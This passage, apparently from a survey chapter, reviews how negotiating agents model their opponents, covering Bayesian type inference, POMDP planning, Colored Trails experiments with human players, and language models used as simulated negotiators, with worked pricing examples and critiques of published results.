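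The first step is difficult because the policy of an opponent who thinks ahead depends on the agent's policy, which the designer has not yet worked out. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a robot that repairs devices alongside a person. The robot doesn't know whether she prefers to start with the device on the left or the one on the right, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. To get her policy for each preference, the method temporarily assumes that she controls both herself and the robot. It solves that easier problem, keeps only her half of the solution, and adds some randomness to it. Both policies then go into a single POMDP, whose solution is the robot's best response to the distribution over them.

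This works because the two partners want the same thing. A buyer who planned as if she could set the seller's prices would expect to get everything for free. But when a negotiation has a known last round, the designer can work backwards from that round.

### A buyer who will pay 40 or 70

Suppose a seller has one item, which is worth nothing to it unsold. The most the buyer will pay is either 40 or 70, with equal probability. The seller names a price. If the buyer refuses, the seller names a second price, and if she refuses again, the talks end. Waiting for the second round multiplies the value of a deal by 0.9 for both sides.

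If the seller could name only one price, it should ask 40, which every buyer accepts. Asking 70 would earn 35 on average.

With two prices, the seller can do better against a short-sighted buyer, who accepts any price within her limit. It asks 70 first. A buyer who refuses must have a limit of 40, so it then asks 40. On average it earns

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 35 + 18 = 53.

A far-sighted buyer with a limit of 70 knows that the second price will be 40. Waiting for it is worth 0.9 × (70 − 40) = 27 to her, so she accepts a first price only if it leaves her at least 27. She refuses anything above 43. If the seller asks 70, buyers of both kinds refuse, the odds stay even, and the seller asks 40 a round late, which is worth 36. The highest first price that would separate the two kinds is 43, and it earns

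0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 39.5,

half a point less than asking 40 at once.

| Seller's prices | Average if high-value buyers are short-sighted | Average if they are far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 43, then 40 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| 70, then 40 | 53 | 36 |

Against far-sighted buyers, offering a second, lower price earns less than the safe price for any delay factor δ below 1. The highest separating price is 70 − 30δ, so the plan earns 35 + 5δ, which is less than 40. Against short-sighted buyers, asking 70 and then 40 earns 35 + 20δ, which is more than the safe price earns for any δ above 0.25.

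The seller knows the buyer's possible limits and their odds in both columns of the table. The columns differ only in how far ahead the buyer is assumed to plan, which determines whether a high first price gains 13 points or loses 4. If the seller wrongly assumes that high-value buyers are short-sighted, it will see more refusals than it expected, which can reveal the mistake. A seller that wrongly assumes they are far-sighted earns 13 points less per sale and cannot detect the mistake, because every buyer accepts a price of 40.

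The buyer's type can also include how she plans. Let q be the probability that a high-value buyer is short-sighted. Asking 70 and then 40 earns 36 + 17q, which is more than 40 when q is above 4/17, or about 24 percent. If q is one half, a refusal of 70 raises the probability that she has the low limit from 1/2 to 2/3, and the plan earns 44.5. The seller needs only a rough estimate of q to choose the offer, as with Clifton's two motives.

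### Probing for the sake of a later offer

The seller's belief contributed surprisingly little to the gain in that example. Even a seller that forgot the refusal would ask 40 in the second round, since 40 is the better price at even odds. The extra 13 points come from charging different buyers different prices.

Information has a value of its own when a later decision depends on it. Suppose that the buyer is short-sighted and comes back for a second item, that the seller names one price for each item, and that earnings from the second sale count for 0.9 as much. Asking 40 both times earns 40 + 36 = 76 and teaches the seller nothing. Asking 70 for the first item reveals her limit, which the seller can then charge for the second:

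0.5 × (70 + 63) + 0.5 × (0 + 36) = 84.5.

The high first price earns 5 points less than the safe one on the first item and 13.5 points more on the second.

An exact solution of the POMDP finds this plan. Methods that need less computation can miss it, and *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* describes two of them. The first assumes that the agent's current belief will never change, which according to the paper is why it falls short of the optimum. In the two-item sale, an agent using this method would value a first price of 70 at 35 + 36 = 71 and a first price of 40 at 76, so it would ask for 40.

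The second method calculates the value of each action against each type separately, then averages these values using the current belief. In effect, it assumes that the seller will know the buyer's type by the next round whatever the seller does now. It values a first price of 40 at 89.5 and a first price of 70 at 84.5, so it also asks 40, even though only the higher price would reveal the buyer's type. The seller ends up with 76 under either method.

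This probe also fails against far-sighted buyers. If a high-value buyer pays more than 40 for the first item, she reveals her limit and will have to pay 70 for the second. If she refuses, she gets the second item for 40, which is worth 27 to her after the delay. She therefore again refuses any first price above 43, and a first price of 43 earns the seller 71, less than the safe 76. Treiman and colleagues' participants turned down more unfair offers when their answers would train an AI, and they may have reasoned a little like this buyer.

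### Bazaar and the opponent's reservation price

Zeng and Sycara's *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (1998) presents Bazaar, an early negotiator of this kind. Its types are the opponent's possible *reservation prices*, or acceptance thresholds in money. Bazaar's general rule is to update the probabilities of these types after each offer, then take the action with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of continuing to talk.

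In their worked example, a buyer believes that a supplier's reservation price is equally likely to be $100 or $90. The buyer also knows that suppliers in this trade usually ask about 17 percent more than they would settle for. It therefore gives an asking price of $117 a probability of 0.30 if the threshold is $100 and 0.05 if it is $90. When the supplier asks for $117, the probability of the $100 threshold rises to

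0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 85.7%.

The buyer in the example offers its average estimate of the supplier's threshold, which rises from $95.00 to $98.57. Zeng and Sycara present this as an improvement, but the average loses the distribution's information that only two thresholds, $90 and $100, are possible. A supplier with a threshold of $100 will refuse $98.57, and one with a threshold of $90 would have accepted $8.57 less. Bazaar's general rule would avoid this mistake by considering the chance of acceptance at each price.

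Zeng and Sycara tested a simplified Bazaar in simulated bargaining over a price between 0 and 100. They drew 500 pairs of thresholds, with the supplier's between 0 and 49 and the buyer's between 50 and 100, so a deal was always possible. A learning agent kept a probability for each of its opponent's 101 possible thresholds and based its offers on the average. An agent that did not learn conceded 1.5 percent at a time until one side accepted.

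| Who learns | Joint utility (maximum 0.25) | Proposals before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

*Joint utility* here means the buyer's gain times the supplier's gain, divided by the square of the distance between their thresholds. Since the two gains always add up to that distance, this score measures only how evenly the parties split it. An equal split scores 0.25, and a split of 82 to 18 scores about 0.15. When both sides learned, they reached agreement faster and divided the gains more evenly, but the total gain was no larger.

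The worst score in the table came when only the buyer learned, although the buyer itself did consistently better then than when both sides learned. Zeng and Sycara suspect that it was taking advantage of a supplier that could not adapt, but they don't report how much it gained. That figure would have been the most useful one for a designer who wants to know how much an agent benefits from keeping a distribution over opponents.

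The published rule for making offers also seems to contain an error. Under this rule, a learning supplier asks for its own threshold plus a tenth of the distance to the buyer's estimated threshold. At the start, the supplier believes the buyer will probably pay 100, so it would open at about 54 or less, and almost every simulated buyer would accept immediately. The reported average of 24 proposals makes more sense if the supplier asked for nine tenths of the distance and the paper has the two weights swapped.

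Zeng and Sycara also prove that a player who updates its beliefs does at least as well as one who doesn't, provided that the game repeats endlessly and each player's initial beliefs allow for the strategy the other is really using. They admit that real negotiations rarely meet the second condition. When it fails, learning can leave a player worse off. Suppose that seven buyers in ten have a limit of 70 and are far-sighted, but the seller's models are all of short-sighted buyers. The seller asks 70, everyone refuses, and it concludes that they can pay only 40 and earns 36. A seller that everyone knows will never lower its price sells to those seven buyers at 70 and averages 49.

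### Opponent types from transcripts of real talks

Bazaar's opponents communicate only through prices. In *Inter-cultural opponent behavior modeling in a POMDP based Automated Negotiating Agent*, Paruchuri, Chakraborty and colleagues (2013) observe that people also explain what they want and why, and that negotiators from different cultures do this differently. Their agent can therefore ask for information or provide it, as well as make offers. Asking a question can be worth a turn because the answer, like the response to a high first price, may change the agent's next offer.

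A POMDP requires the probability of each reply to each move, and few designers could write these down for a conversation between people of different cultures. Paruchuri and colleagues took transcripts of negotiations between people, sorted what the negotiators said into a small set of abstract codes, and estimated the probabilities from those. The companion work *Identifying Culture and Leveraging Cultural Differences for Negotiation Agents* (2012) addresses how to identify negotiators' cultures from their transcripts and predict how the outcomes differ.

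Using data from people to build this agent does not show how well it negotiates with them. The chapter mainly claims that transcripts are enough to build the transition function. But transcripts between two people show how a person responds to another person's moves, and an agent that plans well may make moves that nobody in the transcripts made.

Pucha and Paruchuri (2020), in *Inferring Personality Types for Better Automated Negotiation*, replaced culture with four personality types. *Individualists* want as much as possible for themselves, *cooperators* care about both sides' results, *competitors* want to finish as far ahead of the other side as they can, and *altruists* put the other side first. The state includes the hidden type, both sides' current proposals and their latest moves. After each turn, the agent observes a coded move, such as conceding or repeating a proposal, and one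 of four displayed emotions. There are 21 possible observations, including one for doing nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

The data came from IAGO, a platform where people negotiate with a scripted agent. In this case they negotiated over gold, iron, bananas and spices. Players acted out each personality in 30 negotiations, 20 to build the model and 10 to test it. For each pair of personalities, the model started with equal probability on both and followed a recorded negotiation move by move. The trial counted as a success if the model ended with more than half its probability on the right personality.

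It distinguished altruists from each other type more than 70 percent of the time, and cooperators more than 60 percent. For individualists and competitors, accuracy was between 50 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. If each comparison used ten test negotiations from each type, 60 percent is 12 out of 20, a score that guessing would equal or beat about a quarter of the time. The result for altruists is less impressive than it sounds, because Pucha and Paruchuri defined them by the kind of agreements and concessions that the model observes. They labelled a player an altruist if, for instance, she kept agreeing to proposals without much bargaining.

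Confusing individualists with competitors may not matter much. If they answer offers in the same way, the agent's best offer to each is the same. They might respond differently to a deal that gives both sides more but helps the agent most, since the individualist should accept it and the competitor might not. An agent that planned its own moves could propose such a deal and watch the reply. In this test, however, Pucha and Paruchuri fixed the agent's moves in advance from the recordings, so it could not choose offers to tell the two types apart.

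They also report that the agent earns more reward when it assumes the right type of opponent. They wrote the reward functions themselves, one for each type, and these mainly score whether someone concedes. Higher scores therefore show that the model is consistent with its design, but not that the agent would get more gold when negotiating with a person.

### Inferring goals when the players are learning too

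The opponent types in these negotiators behave in fixed ways, but a real opponent also forms an opinion of the agent and changes her moves as she learns. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, try to infer people's goals from records of such mutual learning. Their method runs on PsychSim, the same software as the wartime negotiator Pynadath had built ten years earlier, but uses a distribution over models where that negotiator had a single model of the player.

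The method has two stages. The first starts with a short list of candidate reward functions, called *baseline profiles*. After each move in the record, it updates the probability of each profile for the player who made the move. These probabilities estimate what her teammate could have believed about her at that moment. The second stage searches for the linear reward that best explains each player's moves, assuming that she was responding to what she believed about her teammate at the time.

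This could prevent a mistake that the wartime agent's model can lead to. That model assumes a fully informed player, so an observer who shared the assumption would have to explain her rising offers by her objectives. Allowing for her uncertainty could let the observer recognise the offers as screening.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated pairs of agents searching for and evacuating disaster victims. It recovered the agents' rewards whether they knew each other's goals or had to infer them, but only with a suitable list of profiles. Profiles close to the teammates' real goals led to rewards similar to the true ones. When the list included profiles with the opposite goals, the second stage did not converge. This is a problem for bargaining, where a designer would want the list to include a hostile opponent.

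### Bayes-adaptive planning with a person who can say no

In *Bayes-adaptive* planning, the agent does not know some of the probabilities in its transition function. It treats them as hidden parts of the state and plans with its future learning in mind, as the seller did in the two-item sale. A person's reactions are part of the transition function, so learning about her becomes part of the planning problem.

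Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, apply this to a machine that helps someone make decisions. (A "centaur" is a human and a machine acting as one.) The machine proposes an action, and the person either lets it happen or overrides it, at some cost in effort to herself. She overrides it when

value of her preferred action − value of the proposed action > cost of overriding,

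with both values calculated from her own, possibly mistaken, point of view. This works much like an acceptance threshold, because she tolerates any proposal that is close enough to what she wanted.

One simulated person is on her way to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets near it she gives in, although she will regret it. Çelikok and colleagues model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + γt, so a nearby treat can outweigh a better meal further away. The machine is not given γ or the penalty she incurs for overriding it. If the penalty is close to zero, she takes control every time they disagree, and the machine can't help her. If it is above about 0.4, she lets the machine drive straight past the shop. In between, she rejects the direct route but accepts a detour two steps longer that avoids the temptation.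 The machine first tries the direct route, she overrides it, and it takes the detour from then on.

In a second simulation, the person overestimates how often her moves will fail. Each move fails one time in ten, but she thinks diagonal moves always fail and the others fail 55 percent of the time. The machine inferred her beliefs and her penalty for overriding it within about 10 of the 100 steps. It then earned more than she would have alone, and more than a machine that ignored her opinions. When Çelikok and colleagues swapped the two models so that the machine held the false beliefs, it learned from her overrides to behave almost as well as she did.

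The method handles an unlimited number of possible people by grouping those who would behave identically. In the doughnut problem, every combination of γ and overriding cost falls into one of six groups. For a single task, the machine only has to find the right group, although people in the same group may behave differently in another task, as the troop-saver and the pessimist did.

In the first simulation, the machine was given that her beliefs were accurate and had to infer how she discounted the future. In the second, it was given how she valued the future and had to infer her beliefs. Neither simulation required it to tell different biases apart, but a negotiator facing someone who won't attack has to consider both kinds of explanation at once.

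Çelikok and colleagues also assume that each simulated person expects the machine to agree with her from the next step onwards, so she has no reason to bluff. She never overrides a tolerable proposal to get a better one later, which would make her the short-sighted buyer in the price example. The assumption is reasonable for a machine that is trying to help, but it removes the bluffing that makes probing unprofitable against a far-sighted opponent.

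### Beliefs about types in recent negotiators

Newer negotiators apply the same update to language. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses dialogues in which two campers divide three kinds of supplies. The system keeps six opponent types, one for each possible ranking of the supplies. At each turn, it scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, updates the six probabilities, and uses them to accept, reject or propose a split. A smaller language model then learns to write out these probabilities as text at every turn, so that someone reviewing a bad offer can see the probabilities behind it.

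A ranking is less informative than a set of weights, because two campers may both put water first even though one would trade it for two units of firewood and the other would not trade it at all. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the opponent. Each hypothesis specifies the weight of each issue and how much the opponent values each option within it. A language model supplies further evidence from what the opponent says.

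This method interprets her offers by assuming that she starts with a high target and lowers it over time. That improves on Bazaar's constant 17 percent, which Zeng and Sycara themselves expected to shrink during a negotiation. It also shows that a system can learn someone's preferences and still use a fixed model of how she bargains. If she repeats her opening offer out of stubbornness, the method can only attribute the repetition to her preferences, because its hypotheses differ in nothing else. Other designs classify how she bargains directly. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes one called ChargingBoul, which sorts opponents by the pattern of their bids and adapts its strategy to match.

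*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests whether negotiating agents form accurate beliefs and use them. The agent bargains over a price with a simulated counterpart whose type is hidden from the agent. It may update its beliefs by any method, from a prompted language model to an explicit planner. The evaluator knows the counterpart's type and policy, so it can calculate how far the agent fell short of the best possible result.

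*TERMS-Bench* tested thirteen language-model agents and found that the strongest closed nearly every deal they could, but differed in how much of the available gain they captured and how well their stated beliefs matched the truth. Closing most deals is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its opponent. The seller that asks everyone for 40 also closes every deal, but against short-sighted buyers it earns 40 when it could have earned 53.

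Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, tested a Bayesian model of the opponent with real people, but gave the model to the person rather than the AI. Thirty-two participants played tenants negotiating a lease with an AI landlord, over one, three, five or seven issues. Each issue had seven options, so there were 823,543 possible leases with seven issues. In half the conditions, a display showed which terms the landlord was likely to accept, with estimates updated after each offer.

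Without the display, participants' results held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply. Participants did better with the display, particularly when there were many issues, and Parmar and Silpasuwanchai report that these gains did not come at the landlord's expense. Every issue offered trades that help both sides. On utilities, for example, the obvious middle option was worth 120 points to the two parties together, while a more generous package was worth 135. In the sale of a single item, by contrast, the buyer loses every point the seller gains by learning the buyer's limit.

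## Models of people learned from their negotiations

Most of the negotiators in the last section chose among opponent types that a designer had written down. A designer can instead record how people bargain and use their offers and replies to estimate how much weight they give to their own gain, the other side's gain and fairness. Much of this work uses a game called Colored Trails, and some researchers then tested agents built from their estimates against new players.

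### Trading chips on a coloured board

In Colored Trails, players move pieces across a small board of coloured squares towards a goal. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour, so a player who lacks a chip for her path has to get it from another player. In the simplest version, one player proposes an exchange of chips and the other accepts or refuses. The computer then moves each piece as close to the goal as its owner's chips allow.

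*Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example of a trade that benefits both players, but unequally. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal, or loses 25 for each square left to go, and earns 10 for each unused chip. The proposer is one square from a blue goal with four chips, none of them blue, so without a trade she scores 40 − 25 = 15. The responder has a blue chip but is stuck two squares away, with a score of −10. If the responder trades the blue chip for one that moves him a square closer, the proposer finishes with 130 points, a gain of 115, and the responder finishes with 5, a gain of 15.

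A single Colored Trails board allows about 40 to 400 exchanges, and this variety helps in estimating what players want. In the ultimatum game, every cent for the responder comes from the proposer, so a generous offer cannot show whether the proposer cares a lot about the other player or little about money. In Colored Trails, two exchanges can benefit the proposer equally but the responder very differently.

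People also bargain differently when they have a task to complete. In *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) gave 16 people the board game and another 16 the same choices as a table of payoffs. Proposers with the table asked for an average gain of 98 points and offered the responder 36, while those with the board asked for 82.3 and offered 47.6. A designer who learned people's weights from payoff tables might therefore underestimate their generosity in a negotiation about real tasks.

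Gal and colleagues argue that hidden payoffs on the board don't explain this, since they report no significant difference with a version that displayed them. But the test result they give for that comparison (t = 2.34 with 29 degrees of freedom) would normally count as significant, so hidden payoffs remain a possible explanation.

### Separating wants from beliefs

A proposer may make a generous offer because she likes to be generous or because she thinks the responder would refuse anything less. Ficici and Pfeffer's model has separate weights for these two explanations. The proposer values an offer at

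U = w₁ × her own gain + w₂ × the responder's gain.

She also has an opinion of what the offer is worth to the responder, V, which is another weighted sum of the two gains with weights of its own. She expects the responder to accept with probability

p = e^V / (e^V + 1 + e^z),

where the 1 stands for refusing every offer and z is how attractive she expects a rival's offer to be. The expected value of the offer to her is U × p. As in the Boltzmann model, she usually chooses offers with high expected values but sometimes makes mistakes.

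Ficici and Pfeffer prove that no two settings of these weights produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. Among offers so good for the responder that acceptance is almost certain, p hardly changes, so the proposer's choices depend only on what the proposer wants. Those choices reveal the weights on what the proposer wants, and choices among riskier offers then reveal the proposer's beliefs. Clifton's two motives were impossible to separate because they affected behaviour only through their sum.

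The proof assumes that people choose as the model describes. A proposer who dislikes risk may make a generous offer to be sure of a deal, and the model can explain this only through what she wants or believes. Ficici and Pfeffer mentioned this possibility and planned to extend the model to cover it.

They fitted the model to 536 proposals by 69 people, who earned a cent for each point. To test whether proposers had accurate beliefs, they first inferred responders' preferences from their replies. They then compared a model in which proposers know these preferences with models with other assumptions. The table converts their measure of fit into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the offer a person made.

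| Assumption about the proposer | Typical probability of her actual offer |
|---|---|
| She picks an offer at random | 0.67% |
| She thinks responders want what she wants | 1.11% |
| She doesn't think about the responder at all | 1.20% |
| Her beliefs about responders are correct | 1.68% |
| Her beliefs may be wrong, but all proposers share them | 1.69% |
| Her beliefs may be wrong and may differ from other proposers' | 1.71% |

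Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that people's beliefs about each other were slightly wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because the advantage of the model that allows wrong beliefs over the one with correct beliefs has a p-value of 0.07. About two thirds of responders cared mainly about their own gain, and the rest were keener to limit the proposer's gain. Three quarters of the proposers acted as if the two kinds were equally common, and the others as if nearly everyone were of the first kind. These estimated errors largely cancel out, and on average the proposers put the share of the first kind at about 62 percent, when it was 67.

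In the second row of the table, a model that assumes people expect others to want the same things they do predicts their offers less well than one that assumes they have no beliefs about others at all. This supports Pynadath and colleagues' warning that a richer theory of mind can be worse than a simple one, at least for prediction.

### Imitating people or exploiting them

Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, then tested agents in a version of the game with two rival proposers and one responder. They learned three models of a human proposer. The simplest ignores the other players, the second considers the responder, and the third considers both the responder and the rival proposer.

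Each model was used to build two agents. An *emulator* makes the offer that a person would most likely make, according to the model. A best-response agent uses the model to predict the rival's offer, combines this prediction with a learned model of the responder, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. Another 59 people played with these agents on 45 starting boards.

| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responder's total gain |
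|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Emulator, simplest model | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Emulator, responder included | 19.8 | 1,325 | 1,418 |
| Emulator, responder and rival included | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best response, simplest model | 14.0 | 1,427 | 527 |
| Best response, responder included | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |
| Best response, responder and rival included | 15.2 | 1,531 | 498 |

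The best emulator earned slightly more than people did, and 164 points more than the best agent designed to maximise its own gain. (Ficici and Pfeffer write "some 250 points" in their text, but their table gives 164.) The two agents made the same predictions about the rival and the responder, and differed only in their goals. The emulator used weights learned from people, while the other counted only its own points.

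Ficici and Pfeffer infer that their model of the responder did not fit the new players and led the best-response agents to predict that people would accept aggressive offers. The emulator used the same model but had little tendency to make such offers, so the model's errors harmed its performance less.

Best-response agents are particularly vulnerable to this kind of error because they choose the offer that seems most profitable, which is often one whose chance of acceptance the model overestimates. Suppose a modest offer is worth 60 points and people accept it 90 percent of the time, while a greedy one is worth 100 and people accept it 40 percent of the time. The modest offer earns 54 points on average and the greedy one 40. If the model puts the greedy offer's chance of acceptance at 60 percent, the agent calculates that it will earn 60 points on average, chooses it, and earns 14 points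 less on average than it would have with the modest offer.

A more accurate model of human proposers tripled the emulator's earnings but raised the best-response agent's by at most about a tenth. The gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary boards, because Ficici and Pfeffer chose boards on which their agents made different offers.

### Learning the weight of fairness

Gal and colleagues had more success with a best-response agent in the two-player game. They modelled the responder's view of an offer as a weighted sum of four quantities:

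- her own gain;
- the two players' combined gain;
- how far her final score would exceed the proposer's;
- how far her gain would exceed the proposer's.

The larger this sum, the more likely she is to accept. They estimated two types of responder from 192 games played by 32 people. Both types gave the most weight to the combined gain. One type, about 36 percent of responders, also gave a lot of weight to finishing ahead, while the other cared more about gaining more from the trade.

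The agent then made the offer that gave it the highest expected score, averaged over the two types. Gal and colleagues compared this agent with human proposers and two agents based on game theory. The *Nash equilibrium* agent assumes that the responder will accept any gain, however small, so it takes as much as it can for itself. The *Nash bargaining* agent chooses the exchange that maximises the product of the two players' gains. Ten new people took part in 21 rounds, in which all four kinds of proposer faced the same boards.

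| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Refused | Made no offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learned agent scored 37 percent more than the equilibrium agent, which made offers that an optimal planner with no interest in fairness ought to accept. On one board, the equilibrium agent proposed 180 for itself and 160 for a responder who would score 150 without a deal. The responder refused. The learned agent's offer of 170 each was accepted.

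The learned agent also asked for favours. On another board, it asked a responder with 170 points to accept 150 so that its own score would rise from 45 to 70, and she agreed. It made four such requests and all succeeded, although the training data contained only one similar case. The equilibrium agent would never make such a request, because in its model people always refuse, so it would never find out that they accept.

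These results conflict with the other experiment, where best-response agents earned less than people. Part of the difference may be that a responder with a rival offer can more easily turn down a greedy one. Gal and colleagues also didn't test an emulator, which might have done better than their learned agent. With only ten people in the final test, the learned agent's lead over human proposers is uncertain (p < 0.1), although its lead over the two game-theoretic agents is statistically clearer.

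Repeated games add another motive, since players can reward or punish what the other did before. In *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, Gal and Pfeffer estimated how much weight players give to this motive and to what they expect their present action to gain them in later rounds. Ten people played 287 games in series of four to ten rounds, swapping roles each time. The learned models predicted 66 to 72 percent of responders' replies, compared with 52 percent for the Nash bargaining rule and 42 percent for a game-theoretic rule that allows for kindness and spite.

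One of those learned models used weights from one-shot games without adjustment. It fitted the proposals in the repeated games worst of all the learned models, but it predicted 68 percent of replies, more than the model with all the reciprocity terms. Weights from one kind of game may therefore be good enough to predict whether people in another kind will accept an offer, but not what they will offer.

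### When the people change

A model can also lose accuracy when the game stays the same but the players change. Ficici and Pfeffer compared their fullest model of a proposer with their simplest on two groups of people. In new games played by the group that supplied the training data, the fullest model gave people's actual offers a typical probability of 6.4 percent, against 5.0 percent for the simplest. For a second group, the figures were 5.5 and 4.9 percent, so the fullest model's advantage shrank by more than half. Some of this loss may come from the boards, if the second group played on boards chosen to make the agents disagree.

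National differences can be larger. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues had students in Israel, Lebanon and the United States play Colored Trails with an agent called PURB. Players in this version could send fewer chips than they had agreed to. PURB tracks how helpful and reliable its partner is, using rules and weights that its designers set by hand. In Gal and colleagues' earlier test in Israel, PURB averaged 143 points a game, compared with 136 for people playing each other.

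Participants in Lebanon kept their agreements 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in the United States and 55 percent in Israel. But they accepted only 39 percent of offers, compared with 75 percent in the United States. Models trained separately on each country predicted replies correctly 75 percent of the time in Lebanon and 73.5 percent in the United States. A single model trained on both countries was correct 65.9 percent of the time.

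Haim and colleagues conclude that designers should learn a separate model for each population. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing whether people in a country usually accept offers. If the published acceptance rates apply to the same offers, predicting that everyone in the United States accepts and everyone in Lebanon refuses would be right about 70 percent of the time. The separate models average 74 percent, and the American model does slightly worse than always predicting acceptance. The joint model might have done nearly as well as the separate ones if its inputs had included the player's country.

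Haim and colleagues compared separate models with a pooled one. They did not train a model in one country and use it in another, so they did not measure how badly such a model would perform or how much an agent relying on it would lose. The gap in acceptance rates suggests that an agent using a model trained on Americans would predict far too many agreements in Lebanon. The cause of the gap is less certain, because the students came from particular colleges in each country and may have differed in more than nationality.

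### Searching for POMDPs that fit a survey

The methods so far estimate weights within one form of model. Pynadath, Rosoff and John (2016), in *Semi-Automated Construction of Decision-Theoretic Models of Human Behavior*, instead searched among many POMDPs that differ in how the person thinks the world works. Their data came from 433 people in Seattle who watched simulated news reports of an anthrax attack and answered questions about whether they would leave the city. The study did not involve negotiation, but its method addresses a problem the wartime agent's designers faced, which was how to choose among possible models of the player.

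Each person's answers supplied most of her POMDP:

1. Her agreement with statements such as "the anthrax attack poses a serious risk to me", on a scale from 1 to 5, became a probability between 10 and 90 percent in her starting belief.
2. Her ranking of four objectives, such as financial stability and her own survival, became the weights in a linear reward.
3. Social scientists who had run the survey proposed a transition function, which specified, for example, whether leaving Seattle makes a person more or less likely to have a full-time job.
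4. The program calculated how strongly she should favour leaving and compared the result with her answer on the same five-point scale.

The third step involves the most guesswork, because the survey did not ask people what effects they expected their actions to have. There are more than 10²⁶⁰ possible transition functions, too many for any program to try. Pynadath and colleagues chose ten changes that might improve the first model, such as making it more dangerous to try to leave, and tested all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

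None of the other models matched more people than the first, which matched 127. The researchers kept that model, then repeatedly added the one that matched the most people not yet matched. Five models together matched 326 people, or 75 percent, and 17 models matched 407.

These figures make the models look more accurate than they are. The published breakdown of the first model's predictions covers 406 people, and the model is right about 126 of them. Predicting the neutral answer, 3, for everyone would be right about 125. The totals for several models are also easy to inflate, because a person counts as matched if any one of the models predicts her answer. Five rules, each predicting a different answer from 1 to 5 for everyone, would match all 433 people but would have no predictive value. To use such a set of models, a negotiator would still have to work out which one fits the person it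 is facing.

The test on a new population has the same weakness, but it makes a fair comparison. Pynadath and colleagues applied the Seattle models to 466 people in the San Francisco area who had answered a similar survey. The first model matched 30 percent of them, about the same as in Seattle, but the first five together matched 66 percent, down from 75. The models added to cover individual differences in Seattle did not carry over well.

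The method is more useful for finding what a model leaves out. Some people said they would take every precaution but still wanted to leave, which the models could not explain. The researchers guessed that these people doubted the precautions would work, and a model with that belief fitted them. Other beliefs or motives might fit too, but the researchers could now write a survey question to test their guess.

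### Language models in place of people

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new test is slow and expensive, so researchers now often use large language models to play the human side of a negotiation when testing or training an agent. A language model can produce thousands of conversations with any personality a researcher asks for, but it is itself a model of a person and may be wrong.

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, compared simulated users with real ones in the same five scenarios. In two of them, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. One was a pure contest over points. In the other, the candidate could lose at most 800 points from a later start, while the manager could gain up to 2,400, so they had something to trade. In the remaining three, the AI had a reason to hide information from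 the user.

The researchers ran 2,000 simulations in which GPT-4o played both sides, then repeated the scenarios with 290 people in place of the simulated users. They varied five features of the AI, including its warmth, expertise and transparency (whether it sometimes showed the user its private reasoning). In the simulations, the user's personality strongly influenced the results. With real people, the AI's features mattered much more, especially its transparency.

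A designer who relied on the simulations might therefore focus on adapting the agent to different personalities and overlook a feature that people respond to strongly. But the two groups are not quite comparable, because half the simulated users had instructions to be disagreeable, while only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, and only 9 of the 116 in the hiring scenarios. Personality might have affected the results more if the human group had included more disagreeable people. The simulations could be roughly right about how a disagreeable person bargains and still misrepresent a population with few such people.

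Cohen and colleagues also cite an attempt to repeat 156 psychology experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects, but at two to three times the size found in people. For a negotiator, this exaggeration could matter as much as getting the direction of an effect wrong, because a tactic that slightly raises a person's chance of accepting might look in simulation like one worth using every time.

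Training makes the agent depend on its simulated partner even more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from a seller played by a second copy of the same model. The buyer learned by trial and error, while the seller stayed fixed. After a deal, the buyer received a reward of

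(budget − price) / |budget − cost|,

where the cost is the lowest price the seller may accept. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, buying at $35 earns 0.75. Failing to agree earns nothing, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The software blocks any sale below cost, so the buyer can't profit from a seller that forgets its own limit.

At first the buyer opened close to its full budget. It soon learned to open much lower, but its low offers then led to deadlock until it learned to argue for its price well enough to get deals again. Liu and colleagues report that it captured more of the available gain than models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers that it had not faced in training and against sellers instructed to be hostile.

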